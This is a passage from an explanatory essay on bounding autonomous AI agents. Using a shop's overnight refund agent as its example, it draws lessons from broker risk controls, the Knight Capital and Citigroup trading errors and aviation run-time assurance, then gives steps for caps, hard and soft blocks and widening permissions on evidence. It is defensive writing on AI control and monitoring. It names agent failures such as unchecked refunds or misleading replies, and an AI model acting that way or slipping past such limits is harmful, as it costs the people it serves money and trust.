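| Refunds to the original card | High | Rarely | Mostly | Hours | Rules and a nightly cap, with the largest refunds held for a person |
| Commands in a coding job | High | Yes, inside a sandbox | Partly | Seconds | A sandbox, with a model reviewer for requests to leave it |
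| Contract emails | Low | No | No | Hours | A person, with the harness holding each email |
| Rewriting product descriptions | High | Until customers rely on them | No | Days | Staged changes, released in batches that a person can read |
| An unfamiliar fault on a live server | Low | Sometimes | No | Minutes | A person on call, with a fixed script until she answers |
| Telling customers whether a product is safe | High | No | No | Minutes | Neither, so take the task away from the agent |
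| Migration with no tested backup | One | No | Partly | Days | Neither, until someone has tested a backup |

The law may already determine the choice, since a high-risk use in the EU will need human oversight regardless of the formula's result.

### Automatic limits in securities markets

Stockbrokers faced a similar choice when trading became too fast for people to check. Some let customers send unfiltered orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

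The regulation, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look mistaken, for instance because of their price or size or because they seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these limits, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year.

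Some firms asked to count only completed trades towards the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before its first orders complete. But the SEC let brokers discount open orders if they could use a sound model to show that many wouldn't go through. The shop's harness follows the same principle if it sets aside the money for each refund before paying it.

The SEC also explains how to divide a limit among systems that don't share a running total. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer on five exchanges may allow $200,000 on each, but may not raise the limit on one exchange because the customer hasn't used the limit on another. If the shop ran four refund agents without a common counter, it could cap each at $500. Some legitimate refunds would then be delayed even though another agent had money left under its cap.

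#### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, a year after the rule first applied. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders because it no longer counted completed shares. It turned 212 small customer orders into over four million trades in about 45 minutes.

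Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool relied entirely on people, yet it didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly find the source. Before the opening, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, and nobody acted on them.

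So Knight had a limit and people watching, but nothing enforced the limit at the point where orders left the firm. The shop's owner would have the same problem if the harness displayed the night's refund total on a dashboard without checking it before each payment.

#### Hard and soft blocks

Brokers also combine limits with human judgement. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until someone releases it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. For an overnight agent, the morning approval queue is a soft block.

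A soft block that people can dismiss easily gives little protection. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the value in the field for the number of units. That created an order for $444 billion, according to The Trade's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The system showed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The Bank of England found that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft, and that traders could override the soft ones without reading them all, which this trader did.

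A hard block on an order's total value would have stopped the whole basket, but the bank had none. The FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, also found that the bank's live monitoring was too slow to escalate alerts about the trades. Recognising that $444 billion was wrong required no judgement, so a hard block suited this mistake better than a prompt.

#### What doesn't carry over

A broker can compare an order with the current market price, but the shop has no comparable figure for whether a lamp arrived broken. The automatic limits in the SEC rule aren't meant to catch everything either. Brokers look for fraud and manipulation after the trades, by checking for patterns across many orders. The shop needs the same kind of search to find its 40 false claims.

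The limits also exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, wrote to the SEC in June 2026 that retail brokers had begun letting customers connect AI agents to their trading accounts. Such an agent could lose a customer's savings through bad trades without exceeding any of the broker's limits. In *GenAI*, FINRA asks firms that use agents to consider where people should oversee them and how to restrict their actions, so for now each firm has to work out its own criteria.

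### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers normally show that software is safe by controlling how it is designed and tested. That is hard for very complex functions, including some that use machine learning. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, sets out another approach for functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM describes this approach as run-time assurance, an alternative to assurance at the design stage.

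In a typical design, a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, such as a minimum height. If it is, a switch hands control from the complex function to a simpler, trusted one. The complex function can then make mistakes without endangering the aircraft, as long as the monitor, the switch and the backup work. The standard therefore requires those three components to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, according to the AI Standards Hub. It also covers how engineers should determine the safety limits. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe work on the standard's second revision.

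The operator of an agent can divide the effort in the same way, and test the monitor much more thoroughly than anyone can test the model. Jobs that, like a flight, can't simply stop also need a backup. For a server running out of disk space, the backup is the fixed script.

The safe boundary is harder to transfer. Engineers can measure height and speed and calculate how early the backup has to take over. The shop can measure refunds per hour, but no instrument measures whether a reply to a customer is misleading.

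### An order of work

An operator can put these controls in place in five steps, shown here for the shop.

1. **Set the bounds.** The owner chooses the nightly cap from what she could afford to lose, then checks it against an ordinary night's refunds. She can add an alert that wakes her at $1,600, since the SEC suggests early warnings as a total nears its limit.
2. **Write rules for the dangers she can state,** such as a wrong card or a second refund on one order, and test them on old complaints.
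3. **Hold the few actions where a person adds enough.** If 2% of the refunds that pass the rules are wrong, and she catches 60% of those at 50 cents a review, checking pays for refunds above about $42. If she caught only 14%, it would pay only above $179, which is more than the agent can refund.
4. **Rehearse refusals.** FINRA recommends testing that hard blocks really trigger. The owner should practise her own part too, such as stopping the agent from her phone, because Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when the trouble began.
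5. **Widen permissions on evidence.** This is the graduated autonomy that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends.

A temporary change to a limit needs an end date. If the owner raises the cap to $4,000 for the night after a sale, the harness should restore the old figure the next morning. FINRA has found that some brokers failed to make sure temporary limits went back to their earlier values.

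For a permanent change, she needs to know how much evidence is enough. If *n* independent actions include no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous actions is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that fewer than one server deletion in 1,000 is dangerous takes about 3,000 deletions with no dangerous ones, or three months of work in the first case. Showing that fewer than one contract email in 100 is dangerous takes about 300 emails with no dangerous ones, or two and a half years at ten a month. The company will probably have changed the model by then, and the count would have to start again.
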